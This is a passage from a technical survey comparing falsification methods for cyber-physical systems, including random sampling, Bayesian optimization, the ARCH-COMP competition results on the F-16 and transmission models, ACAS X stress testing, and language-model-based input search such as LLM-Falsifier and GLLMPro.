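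This advantage is smaller in practice because Part-X also spends time fitting its models. In the ARCH-COMP competition, simulations took up only 39% of its running time on the F-16. If that share also held here, random sampling could run about 2.5 times as many simulations in the same time, which would cut the advantage at 2,338 feet from a factor of 3.4 to about 1.3.

The crashes that random sampling missed were also tiny violations. At 2,338.4 feet, random sampling's worst run cleared the ground by 0.07 feet, or about 2 centimetres, while Part-X's worst run went 0.04 feet below it. Only the Part-X result counts towards the falsification rate, but either would alarm an engineer, and a tester who also looks at the lowest robustness would learn almost the same from both searches.

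### Conflicting F-16 figures

In the competition, the tools' results on the F-16 differ enormously. These figures come from Khandait and colleagues, except for FReaK, which last took part in 2025, and the language model, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested separately:

| Method | Successful attempts out of 10 | Average simulations |
|---|---|---|
| FReaK (searches a linear model fitted to simulations) | 10 | 1.0 |
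| Language model | 10 | 1.0 |
| CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | 10 | 45.9 |
| ConBO-LS (Bayesian optimization) | 10 | 123.0 |
| ATheNA (simulated annealing with a hand-written hint) | 10 | 147.0 |
| FlexiFal (decision tree fitted to simulations) | 10 | 388.5 |
| Part-X | 0 | – |

Random sampling is missing from the table because the sources disagree about it. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list it with no successes in ten attempts. But the competition's previous report, *ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait et al., 2025), says that nobody assessed random sampling on the F-16, and its table has no entry for it. The zero is probably a blank entry miscopied as a failure. Pedrielli and colleagues therefore provide the only real figures for random sampling.

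Part-X's results also seem to conflict, with 50 successes out of 50 in one study and none out of ten in the other. In the competition, Part-X had only 2,000 simulations per attempt, and the problem was probably harder than the one at 2,300 feet. The competition's description gives no starting altitude, but ConBO-LS took a median of 125 simulations to find a failure. If 2% of settings failed, almost nine in ten of its searches would have ended within the 100 points it samples first, so the failure rate was probably lower than that.

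Part-X found no failures, and its 95% interval for the failing share was 0% to 0%. This was falsely reassuring, because five other tools in the two competitions found failures in every attempt. The competition's checking program doesn't support the F-16, so none of these failures has been independently confirmed.

FReaK's figure of 1.0 also needs careful interpretation. According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, FReaK first needs one random simulation to build its model. Either the count excludes that simulation, or the simulation ended in a crash in all ten attempts, which is very unlikely if crashes are rare.

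The language model may have succeeded because the crashes lie in a corner of the feature space. ATheNA's developers studied the aircraft model and wrote a hint to make the roll as high and the pitch as low as possible, which suggests such a corner. A small language model that received only numbered parameters, without their names or the specification, still needed just 3.3 simulations on average. Three parameters give eight corners, so if one fails, a search that tried each corner in turn would need at most eight simulations. Most of the tools in the table needed far more, and nobody reports such a baseline for the F-16.

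### Near-collisions between aircraft

ACAS X is a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

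Failures were extremely rare in one set of almost six million simulated encounters, where a later prototype had a failure probability of 0.017%, or one in about 5,700. In another set, with different encounters, the probability was 1.9%, more than a hundred times as high.

Adaptive stress testing starts from a fixed encounter and searches over what the pilots do next. Their speed, climb and turn commands can change every second for up to 50 seconds. Monte Carlo tree search builds the sequence step by step, choosing only the seed for the simulator's random draws at each step, so it doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. The reward is higher when the aircraft are closer together and when the pilots' manoeuvres are more likely, because the aim is to find the most probable failure rather than the worst one.

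With 2,000 iterations per encounter, the method found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In a separate comparison, Lee and colleagues gave tree search and random sampling the same computing time. Tree search found more near-collisions the longer it ran, while random sampling found none at any time limit. Because the comparison limits time rather than the number of simulations, it accounts for the computing time tree search itself needs.

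The method found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In some of these, all three aircraft received the same instruction and closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, which arises because the systems coordinate in pairs. Many of the other failures required behaviour that Lee and colleagues consider very unlikely, such as a pilot first manoeuvring hard against the instruction. For the other 75 encounters, they can't tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search missed one.

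The method can also look for encounters in which one system fails and another doesn't. In 2,700 encounters, it found 10 in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only its predecessor, TCAS, failed. This fits other evidence that ACAS X is safer, although chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty.

These tests compared tree search only with random sampling. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, describes the cross-entropy method as a systematic way to adapt importance sampling to rare near-collisions. Lee and colleagues accept that the method improves on random sampling but object that it doesn't use the step-by-step structure of an encounter. They didn't test whether this makes it slower than tree search.

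### How far the results rank the samplers

The aircraft tests suggest that guided search is better than random sampling when failures are rare, but they don't favor either when failures are common. They provide little evidence about which guided method is best. No study runs cross-entropy, Bayesian optimization and a bandit sampler on the same aircraft problem, or tests Halton sampling as a way to find a first failure. The competition compares several guided methods on the F-16, but a few extreme settings might have been enough to reveal the failure region.

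The retrained TaxiNet would make a better test. With its best version, the aircraft leaves the runway in about 0.5% of random runs, so random sampling would need about 200 simulations on average to find one failure. A guided search could need far fewer. At 30 seconds per run, an average random search would take less than two hours, so it would be practical to repeat the search many times with each sampler.

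## What does the ARCH-COMP competition show?

The falsification category of ARCH-COMP compares more tools than any of the driving or aircraft tests, and its teams all use the same simulated machines and rules. It also includes uniform random sampling, which finds most of the failures without guidance.

### Models and rules

In 2026, the competition had 30 requirements, spread over eight groups of models:

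| Model | What the search varies | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | Throttle and brake | 10 |
| Fuel control of an engine | Throttle and engine speed | 3 |
| Magnet held in the air by a neural-network controller | Target position | 3 |
| Chasing cars, a line of five in which four follow the first | Throttle and brake of the first car | 6 |
| F-16 | Starting angles | 1 |
| Steam condenser with a neural-network controller | One input signal | 1 |
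| Pacemaker | Desired minimum heart rate | 1 |
| Synthetic models | One or two input signals | 5 |

One requirement for the transmission is that the road speed stay below 120 for 20 seconds, and another is that the engine speed stay below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds. Four require the car to stay in a given gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Three more limit the road speed only if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, and the last requires all three of these to hold.

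Inputs that change over time come in two formats. In the free format, each team decides how many control points to use and how to interpolate between them, as long as the choice doesn't use knowledge of the solution. In the fixed format, the rules prescribe the form of the signal. The chasing cars, for example, get new throttle and brake values every five seconds for 100 seconds, which makes 40 parameters.

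Each team runs its tool on its own computers, making ten attempts at each requirement with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt, and submits the inputs it found. An organiser then checks that the inputs stay within the allowed ranges and violate the requirement, and that the reported robustness matches the verdict. Khandait and colleagues name no winner because the tools work in very different ways, cover different requirements and sometimes need tuning for each requirement.

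### From 2017 to 2026

The category's first report, in 2017, gave preliminary results. In 2020, each tool had 50 attempts per requirement, with at most 300 simulations per attempt (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report*). The results didn't include random sampling. One team checked its own counterexamples, but the organisers didn't check those of all the tools until 2021.

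By 2024 the rules had changed to ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. Longer attempts give tools a better chance of finding rarer failures, but fewer attempts measure the falsification rate less precisely. If a tool succeeds in all 50 of 50 attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is above 94%, but if it succeeds in all ten of ten, we can only be 95% confident that the rate is above 74%.

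*ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report* (Khandait, Formica and colleagues, 2024) also dropped the column that gave the share of running time spent on simulation, because the teams had calculated it with different formulas. The column hasn't returned to the main tables, so they don't show how long a tool computes between simulations. This favours tools that do a lot of computation for each simulation.

The models have changed much less than the tools. The transmission, the magnet, the chasing cars, the F-16 and the steam condenser were in the 2020 competition, so some teams have had years to adjust their tools to them. Ernst and colleagues already asked for harder problems, and the competition added the synthetic models in 2025.

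### How far random sampling gets

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tabulate 21 requirements in the free format, from five of the models. Random sampling did as follows:

| Result of ten random searches | Requirements |
|---|---|
| All ten succeeded | 12 |
| Some succeeded | 3 |
| None succeeded | 2 |
| Nobody ran them | 4 |

Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) state in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* that nobody assessed random sampling on the steam condenser or on two of the magnet requirements. The zeros for these in their table therefore stand for missing results, as the zero for the F-16 does.

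Random sampling always succeeded on 12 of the 17 requirements it was tried on. On ten of these, it needed fewer than 80 simulations on average, so even a perfect guided search could save only a few dozen. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports all print the same figures, so the results come from a single set of runs.

The input format can matter more than the sampler. On the first-gear requirement, random sampling succeeded once in ten attempts in the free format. In the fixed format it succeeded every time, after 21 simulations on average. The second-gear requirement was harder in the fixed format, taking 74 simulations instead of 4. The fixed format lets the throttle jump, whereas interpolated signals often change smoothly. A jump may make the gearbox shift twice in quick succession, but none of the reports tests this explanation.

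CRLFal and FlexiFal ran only in the fixed format, and their teams copied the results into the free-format table, so that table mixes results from both formats. ForeSee's transmission and chasing-cars results are also identical in both tables. In the free-format table, ForeSee looks far better than random sampling on the first-gear requirement, with ten successes after an average of 34 simulations, compared with a single success for random sampling. But in the fixed format, random sampling was faster than ForeSee.

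### Counting the failed attempts

The averages in the competition's tables are supposed to cover successful attempts only, so they can make a poor search look quick. On the fourth-gear requirement in the free format, random sampling succeeded in three of ten attempts, after 932 simulations on average. The other seven used all 1,500. The total is

3 × 932 + 7 × 1,500 = 13,296 simulations

for three counterexamples, or about 4,400 each. Since random draws are independent, it makes no difference how they were divided into attempts, and 3/13,296 is the most plausible value of the failure probability p. With only three counterexamples, the estimate is rough. The true average wait could be anywhere from about 1,500 to 21,000 simulations.

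Readers can infer almost nothing about how rare the failure is from the printed average of 932. If failures are very rare, a successful attempt is about equally likely to end at any simulation up to the limit. The average for successful attempts is then close to 750, half the limit, whether the true wait is 10,000 simulations or a million.

Dividing all simulations by the number of successes gives a fairer comparison. For a guided tool, the result is the cost per counterexample if the tester restarts the search whenever it reaches the limit. Part-X had a limit of 2,000 simulations instead of 1,500:

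| Requirement | Tool | Successes | Printed average | Simulations per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth gear | Random | 3 | 932 | 4,432 |
| Fourth gear | Part-X | 3 | 863 | 5,529 |
| All gaps between the chasing cars stay above 7.5 | Random | 7 | 338 | 981 |
| All gaps between the chasing cars stay above 7.5 | Part-X | 9 | 682 | 904 |

On the chasing cars benchmark, random sampling is twice as fast as Part-X by the published averages, but the two are about equal when failed attempts are included.

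Not every team seems to have followed the rule on averages. In the fixed format, conBO's entry for the fourth chasing-cars requirement lists one success, a mean of 1,387 simulations and a median of 1,500. The mean and median of a single success would be equal, so these figures probably include the nine failed attempts at the full 1,500 simulations each.

### Where guidance gains, and where it doesn't

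The next table compares random sampling with Part-X and FReaK in the free format. Each entry gives the successes out of ten, followed by the printed average:

| Requirement | Random | Part-X | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road speed below 120 | 0 | 10; 35 | 10; 5 |
| First gear | 1; 923 | 0 | 10; 9 |
| Fourth gear | 3; 932 | 3; 863 | 10; 2 |
| Magnet settles near its target | 10; 39 | 10; 15 | 10; 2 |
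| Chasing cars, no. 3 | 10; 78 | 10; 23 | 10; 6 |
| Chasing cars, no. 4 | 0 | 0 | 10; 177 |
| Chasing cars, no. 5 | 10; 29 | 10; 46 | 10; 48 |
| Pacemaker | 8; 572 | 10; 24 | 0 or not run |

Part-X's gain over random search is clearest on the road-speed limit. Ten random searches found no failure in a total of 15,000 simulations, so with 95% confidence, random search needs at least 5,000 on average to find one. If both methods searched the same kind of input, Part-X was more than 140 times as fast. On the pacemaker, Part-X needed 24 simulations to find a failure, while random sampling needed about 950 on average.

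In both cases the failures seem to lie in a corner of the feature space. The car exceeds the speed limit with full throttle and no braking, and ATheNA's developers wrote a hint for the pacemaker that directs the search toward the lowest possible heart rate. Bayesian optimization tends to test extreme values, but a search can also test them without learning anything. In 2020, the toolbox Breach began each attempt by trying up to 64 corners. It found a violation of the speed limit in all 50 attempts after 11 simulations each, about a third as many as Part-X needed. Ernst and colleagues take such consistently quick successes as a sign that extreme inputs or a short exploration are enough to falsify a requirement.

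Trying corners is not a reliable shortcut either. Breach used only three control points for the throttle and two for the brake in that test. The fixed format has far more corners than the 64 it tried, and there Breach found no input that broke the speed limit in 50 attempts.

CRLFal makes the strongest case for guidance in 2026. It ran the 16 transmission and chasing-cars requirements in the fixed format and found a counterexample in 158 of 160 attempts, with at most 100 simulations each. The organisers confirmed all 158. Here are some of its results, next to those of random sampling, ForeSee and ARIsTEO, a tool that searches a fast approximation of the system:

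| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | ARIsTEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road speed below 120 | 0 | 10; 31 | 8; 473 | 0 |
| Engine speed below 4,750 | 10; 19 | 10; 21 | 7; 52 | 10; 22 |
| First gear | 10; 21 | 10; 41 | 10; 34 | 10; 14 |
| Second gear | 10; 74 | 10; 13 | 10; 51 | 10; 9 |
| With low engine speed, road speed below 50 for 8 seconds | 10; 472 | 10; 53 | 10; 252 | 4; 982 |
| Chasing cars, no. 2 | 10; 12 | 10; 4 | 0 | 10; 11 |
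| Chasing cars, no. 4 | 0 | 8; 44 | 8; 523 | 0 |
| Chasing cars, all gaps above 7.5 | 6; 397 | 10; 40 | 10; 102 | 8; 231 |

CRLFal beat random sampling on 13 of the 16 requirements. On the other three, random sampling needed at most 21 simulations, so there was little to gain.

ForeSee's results are more mixed. It helped on the fourth chasing-cars requirement and on the one about all gaps. But it failed three times on the engine-speed limit and every time on the second chasing-cars requirement, where random sampling always succeeded, taking a few simulations on average. These last two requirements each contain a single condition, so ForeSee has no condition to choose and depends on its hill climbing, which can get stuck.

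### A fair comparison for conBO

ConBO's shared budget of 1,500 simulations makes its figures hard to compare with those of most tools, except random sampling. Random draws don't depend on the requirement, so a tester can score the same 1,500 simulations against every requirement, and the chance of finding a counterexample to each requirement is the same as in a separate random search of the same size. This works if all the requirements use the same inputs, as they do in the fixed format.

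On the ten transmission requirements in the fixed format, conBO and random sampling each found 90 counterexamples out of a possible 100. ConBO found violations of the road-speed limit in half of its attempts, while random sampling found none, but conBO did worse on two of the if-then requirements. On the six chasing-cars requirements, conBO found 51 counterexamples out of 60 and random sampling found 46. On the transmission requirements in the free format, conBO found 75 and random sampling found 74.

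One reason for the tie is that many of these requirements fail within conBO's first 100 points, which it picks without using its model. conBO's advantage should appear on benchmark models with several requirements that are all hard to break, but the competition has few of those.

### Tools that build a model of the system

Bayesian optimization predicts only the score. FReaK, ARIsTEO and FalCAuN predict how the system behaves over time, so they learn from the whole trace of each simulation rather than from one number. FlexiFal also predicts the score, but with a decision tree.

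**FReaK** fits a linear model to the simulated traces. Real systems are rarely linear, so it adds up to 20 functions of the system's state as extra variables, which can make a linear description more accurate. This is known as Koopman linearization. FReaK then works in a loop:

1. Calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the linear model can get to with the allowed inputs.
2. Translate the specification into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables can take only whole values. These can encode choices such as which part of an "or" holds.
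3. Let a solver find the trajectory with the lowest robustness in the reachable set.
4. Simulate the real system with the input of that trajectory. If it doesn't fail, add the trace to the data, refit the model and repeat.

In 2025, FReaK succeeded in all ten attempts at each of the 21 free-format requirements and was the best tool on 20 of them. The exception was the fifth chasing-cars requirement, where random sampling was faster than every tool.

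FReaK was less dominant in the fixed format. On the fourth-gear requirement it needed 103 simulations, more than twice as many as random sampling needed. On the fourth chasing-cars requirement, its average rose from 177 simulations in the free format to 1,350 in the fixed format. In the free format, a team can describe the input with few control points, which makes both the model and the search smaller. Some of FReaK's lead may therefore come from its inputs, and nobody has reported results for random sampling with the same inputs.

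FReaK didn't take part in 2026, so it never competed directly against CRLFal. Their fixed-format results suggest that neither is better on every requirement. FReaK needed 5 simulations on the road-speed limit and CRLFal needed 31, but on the fifth chasing-cars requirement CRLFal needed 5 and FReaK needed 48.

**ARIsTEO** is meant for systems that take hours to simulate. It uses a single simulation to fit a formula that predicts the next output as a weighted sum of recent outputs and inputs. It searches this fast approximation with S-TaLiRo and runs the real system only to check a suspected failure. If the real system does not fail, ARIsTEO adds the new data and refits the formula.

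ARIsTEO works well where its simple formula captures what matters. It needed 9 simulations to break the second-gear requirement, while random sampling needed 74. It also broke a fuel-control requirement every time, after 6 simulations on average, while random sampling never did. But it did worse than random sampling on several of the if-then requirements.

ARIsTEO's results also vary between years. In the free format, one if-then requirement limits the road speed to 65 for 20 seconds. ARIsTEO broke it in all ten attempts in 2025 and in none in 2026. Chance can't explain this difference. Khandait and colleagues report no change in the model or the tool's settings, though the teams use different computers and versions of the simulation software.

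**FlexiFal** simulates a set of inputs and fits a decision tree, which cuts the feature space into boxes and predicts a robustness for each. It picks a box with negative predicted robustness or, if there is none, the box whose prediction is closest to zero, and runs random simulations inside it. If none of them fails, it collects more data and fits a new tree.

The initial simulations make FlexiFal slow on easy problems. On the third-gear requirement, random sampling needed 1.5 simulations on average, while FlexiFal needed 75. FlexiFal did better on a fuel-control requirement, where it found a violation every time after 170 simulations and random sampling never found one. However, its developers used trial and error to find the smallest initial data set that still led to success on each requirement. The results don't count the simulations run in those trials, which a tester with a new system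 would also have to run.

In 2024, an earlier version of the tool, NNFal, left even more out of its simulation count. It used a neural network instead of a tree and averaged only 1.2 simulations for one chasing-cars requirement, but that figure excluded all the simulations used to train the network.

**FalCAuN** uses simulations to learn a finite-state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them, that represents the system. For the transmission, it allows three throttle values and two brake values, which can change every two seconds. A model checker then searches all of the machine's behaviours for a violation. If the real system doesn't fail in the same way, FalCAuN corrects the machine.

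In the free format, FalCAuN broke the road-speed limit in all ten attempts, after 448 simulations each. Its allowed input values already included full throttle and no braking, the right inputs for exceeding that limit. On the engine-speed limit, it needed 128 simulations, while random sampling needed 8. FalCAuN can reuse a learned machine for further requirements, so a tester with many requirements should need fewer simulations than these separate counts suggest.

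### What checking has revealed

FalCAuN samples the system's output only at certain moments, though it also records the highs and lows in between, so it can report failures that don't exist. In 2024 it reported four counterexamples to the fourth chasing-cars requirement, and the organisers could confirm none of them. To meet that requirement, the gap between the last two cars must reach a safe size and stay safe for a while. If this happens between two sampled moments, FalCAuN wrongly reports a failure.

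Part-X reported ten successes on one fuel-control requirement, but the organisers confirmed none of the counterexamples. The results look wrong even without that check. Part-X took 34 simulations on average to reach a success, yet it estimated that between 59% and 73% of the feature space fails. If more than half of the space failed, the first failure should turn up within about two simulations, and random sampling would hardly have missed it in ten attempts.

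Checks can also reject correct results. ARIsTEO submitted throttle values just below the limit of 61.2 degrees, and the file format rounded them up to exactly 61.2, a value the rules forbid. On the magnet requirements, the checking program's results differed from those of ARIsTEO and ATheNA, but the organisers checked the cases by hand in 2025 and found the counterexamples correct. The program's developer had left the competition, so nobody had time to find the error.

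Results from before 2021 need more caution. In 2020, ARIsTEO reportedly found a failure of the steam condenser in all 50 attempts, each time on the first simulation. From 2024 to 2026, it found none in ten attempts a year. The printed requirement is the same, but the tool, the model or its settings may have changed, and the organisers didn't check the 2020 counterexamples.

The limit of 1,500 simulations isn't always followed either. In 2025, FReaK averaged 1,724 simulations on one chasing-cars requirement, and FlexiFal averaged 7,000 on one synthetic model.

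### Synthetic models and learned components

Apart from the synthetic models, only four of the 25 requirements involve a learned component. Three concern the magnet and one the steam condenser, and both systems use a small neural network as the controller. None of the systems has a camera, so the results provide little evidence about failures that begin with a misread image, as with the orange car behind the cones. Robustness may jump from one scene to the next in a camera-based system, whereas it changes smoothly for a gearbox. A tool such as FReaK would also have to predict what the network detects as well as how the car moves.

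The five synthetic models come from FalBenchGen, a program that generates test problems. It starts with a temporal-logic formula and input and output traces that satisfy it, then trains a recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences, to reproduce the traces. This network is the system that the tools test. FalBenchGen can produce many new problems whose formulas combine "always", "eventually", "and" and "or" in different ways, so tools can't rely on years of tuning on the same few benchmarks.

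The models run for 24 seconds, and each input can change at most every six seconds, so the search has only four or eight parameters. Finding failures is still hard. In 2026, ForeSee succeeded in five, six and four of ten attempts on three of the models and never on the other two.

No tool found a counterexample for the SB2 model in either year. A counterexample needs the output to be at most 90 at some moment and to stay at 50 or above for the next six seconds. Khandait and colleagues call SB2 an interesting challenge for future competitions, but they don't state whether a counterexample exists. The model has one input with at most four pieces, so a grid with ten values for each piece would take 10,000 simulations, fewer than ten ordinary attempts use.

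The competition has no random sampling entry for any of the synthetic models. On the older models, random sampling showed that many requirements were easy to falsify. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the tools' success on the synthetic models comes from guidance.

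## Does knowing what the parameters mean speed up the search?

A numerical sampler treats throttle as an unlabeled dimension, so it has to run simulations to find that a higher value makes the car faster. A driver already knows this and would test a speed limit with full throttle and no braking. A search can get such knowledge from an engineer or a language model.

### Adding an engineer's hint to the score

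ATheNA takes the engineer's knowledge as a second score. Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, combine the two scores as

score = p × robustness + (1 − p) × hint,

and simulated annealing minimizes the result. If the car's speed must stay below 120, a simple hint is the average brake value minus the average throttle value, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The hint is −1 with full throttle and no braking, and 1 in the opposite case. Only negative robustness counts as a failure, so a bad hint can slow the search but can't produce a false counterexample.

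Formica and colleagues tested 39 combinations of requirement and input range from the ARCH-COMP models, running 50 searches of up to 300 simulations for each. The table shows the share of searches that succeeded:

| Requirement | Robustness only | Hint only | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road speed below 120 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| The same, with more throttle and a weaker brake | 18% | 78% | 78% |
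| First gear | 4% | 36% | 12% |
| Fourth gear | 4% | 62% | 50% |
| With low engine speed, road speed below 35 for 4 seconds | 100% | 40% | 96% |
| All gaps between the chasing cars stay above 7.5 | 62% | 42% | 80% |
| F-16 stays above the ground | 76% | 100% | 100% |

Across all 39 combinations, the equal mix raised the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with either score alone. Choosing the best p for each requirement raised it by about 12 points, but the researchers chose p using the same searches they report, which overstates the gain.

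In the first row, the hint was right but hardly helped. Full throttle takes the car only 0.2 over the limit, so the search has to land almost exactly in one corner of a ten-parameter space, and annealing rarely does. An engineer with the same idea could have simulated full throttle directly and found the failure in one run.

One objection is that writing the hint already requires an idea of where the failure lies. Formica and colleagues say they knew only the requirements and the general behaviour of each model. They spent about five hours studying each model, including about ten trial runs, and then about five minutes writing each hint. Yet their hint for first gear steers the first three throttle values towards 35%, 0% and 50% under heavy braking, which is close to specifying a counterexample. In five hours, a random search could run 50,000 simulations of the transmission at 0.36 seconds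 each, but only 300 of a system that takes a minute per run.

Two students with much less preparation, given only short descriptions, took about six minutes per hint. For five of the six requirements, a search using at least one student's hint found a failure. However, the test didn't include searches without a hint, and for one of those five requirements, searches guided by robustness alone always found a failure in the main experiment.

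When the engineer's idea is wrong, the hint makes the search worse. On the requirement about low engine speed, using the hint alone cut the success rate from 100% to 40%, although combining it with robustness recovered most of the loss.

### One round of LLM-Falsifier

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published LLM-Falsifier in September 2026. It asks a language model for the next input directly, so no annealing has to follow a hint. For the same speed limit, a round could go like this:

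1. A program takes the names and ranges of the inputs from the simulation model's files and the name of the output from the specification. The resulting prompt contains the formula and lists ten numbers to choose, seven for throttle and three for brake, each with its time.
2. The language model returns ten numbers. Suppose they are full throttle at the first three control points (0, 8.3 and 16.7 seconds) and zero for everything else.
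3. The simulator interpolates between these values and runs the car. The speed peaks at 119.6 within the first 20 seconds, so the robustness is about 0.4.
4. The program adds the run to the prompt, with its robustness, the speed at several times and the moment that decided the score. Here that moment is 20 seconds, when the speed was 119.6.
5. The language model proposes another input. The throttle had already dropped to about 65% by 20 seconds, on its way to zero at 25. Holding it at 100% brings the speed to 120.2, which is a counterexample.

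The prompt keeps the ten most recent runs. In the main tests, the language model proposed a counterexample on its first attempt in all ten searches. A smaller model with visible reasoning wrote, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

### Results on 21 requirements

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran ten searches on each of 21 free-format requirements, using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and at most 100 simulations per search. They ranked the tools by number of successful searches, then by average number of simulations. Against the tools from the 2025 competition, LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties with FReaK. On six requirements, all ten of its searches succeeded on the first simulation.

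Three of the six requirements were easy to break, with random sampling needing only 8 to 15 simulations on average. The results on the if-then requirements are more impressive, with averages of 3 to 5 simulations, compared with 59 to 251 for random sampling. Robustness guides a search poorly here, because the large engine-speed margins can hide progress in road speed. The formula shows that a counterexample needs a low engine speed and a high road speed in the same run.

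One of the six first-simulation successes looks doubtful. It involves the requirement on the magnet that a neural network holds in the air, with the target position kept between 1.95 and 2.05. Three language models broke this requirement immediately, one of them even without names in the prompt. But Formica and colleagues found no failure in 350 searches over the same range, and neither did conBO, which runs in the same toolbox as LLM-Falsifier. FReaK did break it in all ten attempts in 2025, but only after 192 simulations on average. The immediate successes may therefore come from a difference in the set-up. The organisers of the competition haven't checked LLM-Falsifier's counterexamples because it didn't take part.

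### How much the names contribute

To find out which information helps, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, four different prompts. The first contained only numbered parameters with their ranges and the robustness of past runs. The second added the formula and the names, the third added past outputs, and the fourth added the deciding moment. The table shows successes out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations:

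| Requirement | Numbers only | + formula and names | + outputs | + deciding moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road speed below 120 | 9; 25 | 10; 1.4 | 10; 1.4 | 10; 1.2 |
| With low engine speed, road speed below 50 for 8 seconds | 5; 60 | 9; 51 | 10; 14 | 10; 9 |
| Second gear | 10; 7 | 10; 9 | 10; 5 | 10; 7 |
| Chasing cars, no. 3 | 10; 15 | 10; 1 | 10; 1 | 10; 1 |
| Chasing cars, no. 5 | 10; 12 | 5; 59 | 4; 50 | 7; 29 |

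Adding names and the formula made a large difference on the speed limit and the third chasing-cars requirement, but the second prompt added both, so the test can't separate their effects. On the if-then requirement, past outputs helped more. On the fifth chasing-cars requirement, the search did best without names. That requirement's formula nests several conditions on the gaps between cars, and a plan based on common sense may seem plausible but not work.

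Even when given only numbers, the language model found a violation of the speed limit in nine of ten searches, whereas random sampling found none in 15,000 simulations. Part of the model's advantage therefore doesn't depend on knowing what the parameters mean, and may come from trying extreme values early.

### Model choice and failures

With the full prompt, gpt-5-mini found a violation of the requirement on all gaps between the chasing cars in every search, after 9 simulations on average. The smaller gpt-5-nano succeeded once, and the open model gpt-oss-20b never did. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran gpt-5-mini with high reasoning effort and the other two with low effort, so either the model or the effort could explain the difference. On the fifth chasing-cars requirement, gpt-oss-20b was the fastest of the three.

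LLM-Falsifier with gpt-5-mini never found a violation of four of the 21 requirements: first gear, fourth gear, the steam condenser and a version of the magnet requirement with a looser tolerance. For the gears, the score has plateaus, and the signal names don't indicate when the gearbox shifts. Random sampling also rarely succeeds on the two gear requirements, so 100 simulations may have been too few.

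On the standard magnet requirement, LLM-Falsifier found a counterexample in one of ten searches, on the 97th simulation. The ten searches used almost 1,000 simulations in total. Random sampling needed 39 on average and would succeed within 100 simulations in over 90% of searches, so a small budget doesn't explain LLM-Falsifier's result. The magnet and the steam condenser are the only systems in this test with a learned component, and LLM-Falsifier did badly on both, apart from the doubtful first-simulation result.

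### GLLMPro in the 2026 competition

GLLMPro, from Åbo Akademi University in Finland, also uses a language model to propose inputs. Its prompt contains the specification, the system's inputs and outputs with their original names, and the robustness of earlier runs. The model proposes up to eight inputs at a time, and a filter discards any that are malformed, out of range or already tested. Each proposal includes a short reason and a reference to the earlier test it builds on, so developers can check afterwards whether the search was exploring or refining.

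The team used OpenAI's GPT-5 with low reasoning effort and the usual limit of 1,500 simulations. The table compares some of the fixed-format results that Khandait and colleagues report with those of random sampling and CRLFal, which learns from rewards and receives no names:

| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road speed below 120 | 0 | 10; 31 | 10; 1 |
| Engine speed below 4,750 | 10; 19 | 10; 21 | 10; 1 |
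| Fourth gear | 10; 48 | 10; 23 | 10; 161 |
| With low engine speed, road speed below 35 for 4 seconds | 10; 157 | 10; 34 | 10; 31 |
| All three if-then requirements together | 10; 149 | 10; 43 | 10; 351 |
| Chasing cars, no. 5 | 10; 37 | 10; 5 | 7; 251 |
| Pacemaker | 6; 576 | not run | 10; 5 |

GLLMPro has results for 19 of the 30 requirements, and 18 of these also have a result for random sampling. If failed attempts are counted at their full budget, GLLMPro was clearly faster than random sampling on 11 of the 18, about equal on two and slower on five. It was very fast where an extreme input is enough to cause a failure. CRLFal was more consistent. It succeeded in every attempt on the 14 requirements that both tools ran, and its average for each was at most 53 simulations.

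GLLMPro's results on the combined if-then requirement show how much it depends on the wording of the task. Any input that breaks the 4-second requirement also breaks the combination, so the combination can't be harder to break. Yet GLLMPro needed 11 times as many simulations to break the combination as to break the 4-second requirement, while random sampling needed about the same number for both.

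GLLMPro also did well in a case where names offer little guidance. It broke the looser magnet requirement in all ten attempts, after 170 simulations on average. No other tool succeeded more than five times in the fixed format in 2026, although ForeSee succeeded nine times in the free format. LLM-Falsifier never broke this requirement, but it too used the free format, and it stopped after 100 simulations.

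### Could the models have seen the answers?

The competition's models and validation results are public, and the 2022 paper on ATheNA describes in plain English which inputs to try for each requirement, including the F-16's. A language model may have seen this advice in its training data, a problem known as benchmark contamination, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues don't discuss.

None of the three language models found a counterexample for first gear, which is evidence against simple recall. The published hint gives three throttle values in exactly the format that LLM-Falsifier uses, and annealing with that hint alone succeeded in 36% of searches. For the speed limit and the F-16, however, memory and common sense lead to the same input, so we can't determine from the results which one the models used. Hiding the names doesn't fully disguise the transmission either, because its seven parameters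 from 0 to 100 and three from 0 to 325 may be enough to identify it.

A better test would swap the labels "throttle" and "brake". A search that relies on names should slow down, and the size of the slowdown would show how quickly it recovers from a wrong assumption. Neither team reports a test with misleading names or with a system built after the language model was trained.

The competition's synthetic models would also help answer this question, since their outputs have names like "b" and no physical meaning. Neither language-model tool has results for them. ATheNA does, because its developers could learn how the models behave by experimenting. For one model, they wrote a hint to keep the input high for 12 seconds and then low. ATheNA succeeded in all ten attempts, after 207 simulations on average, while ForeSee succeeded in four.

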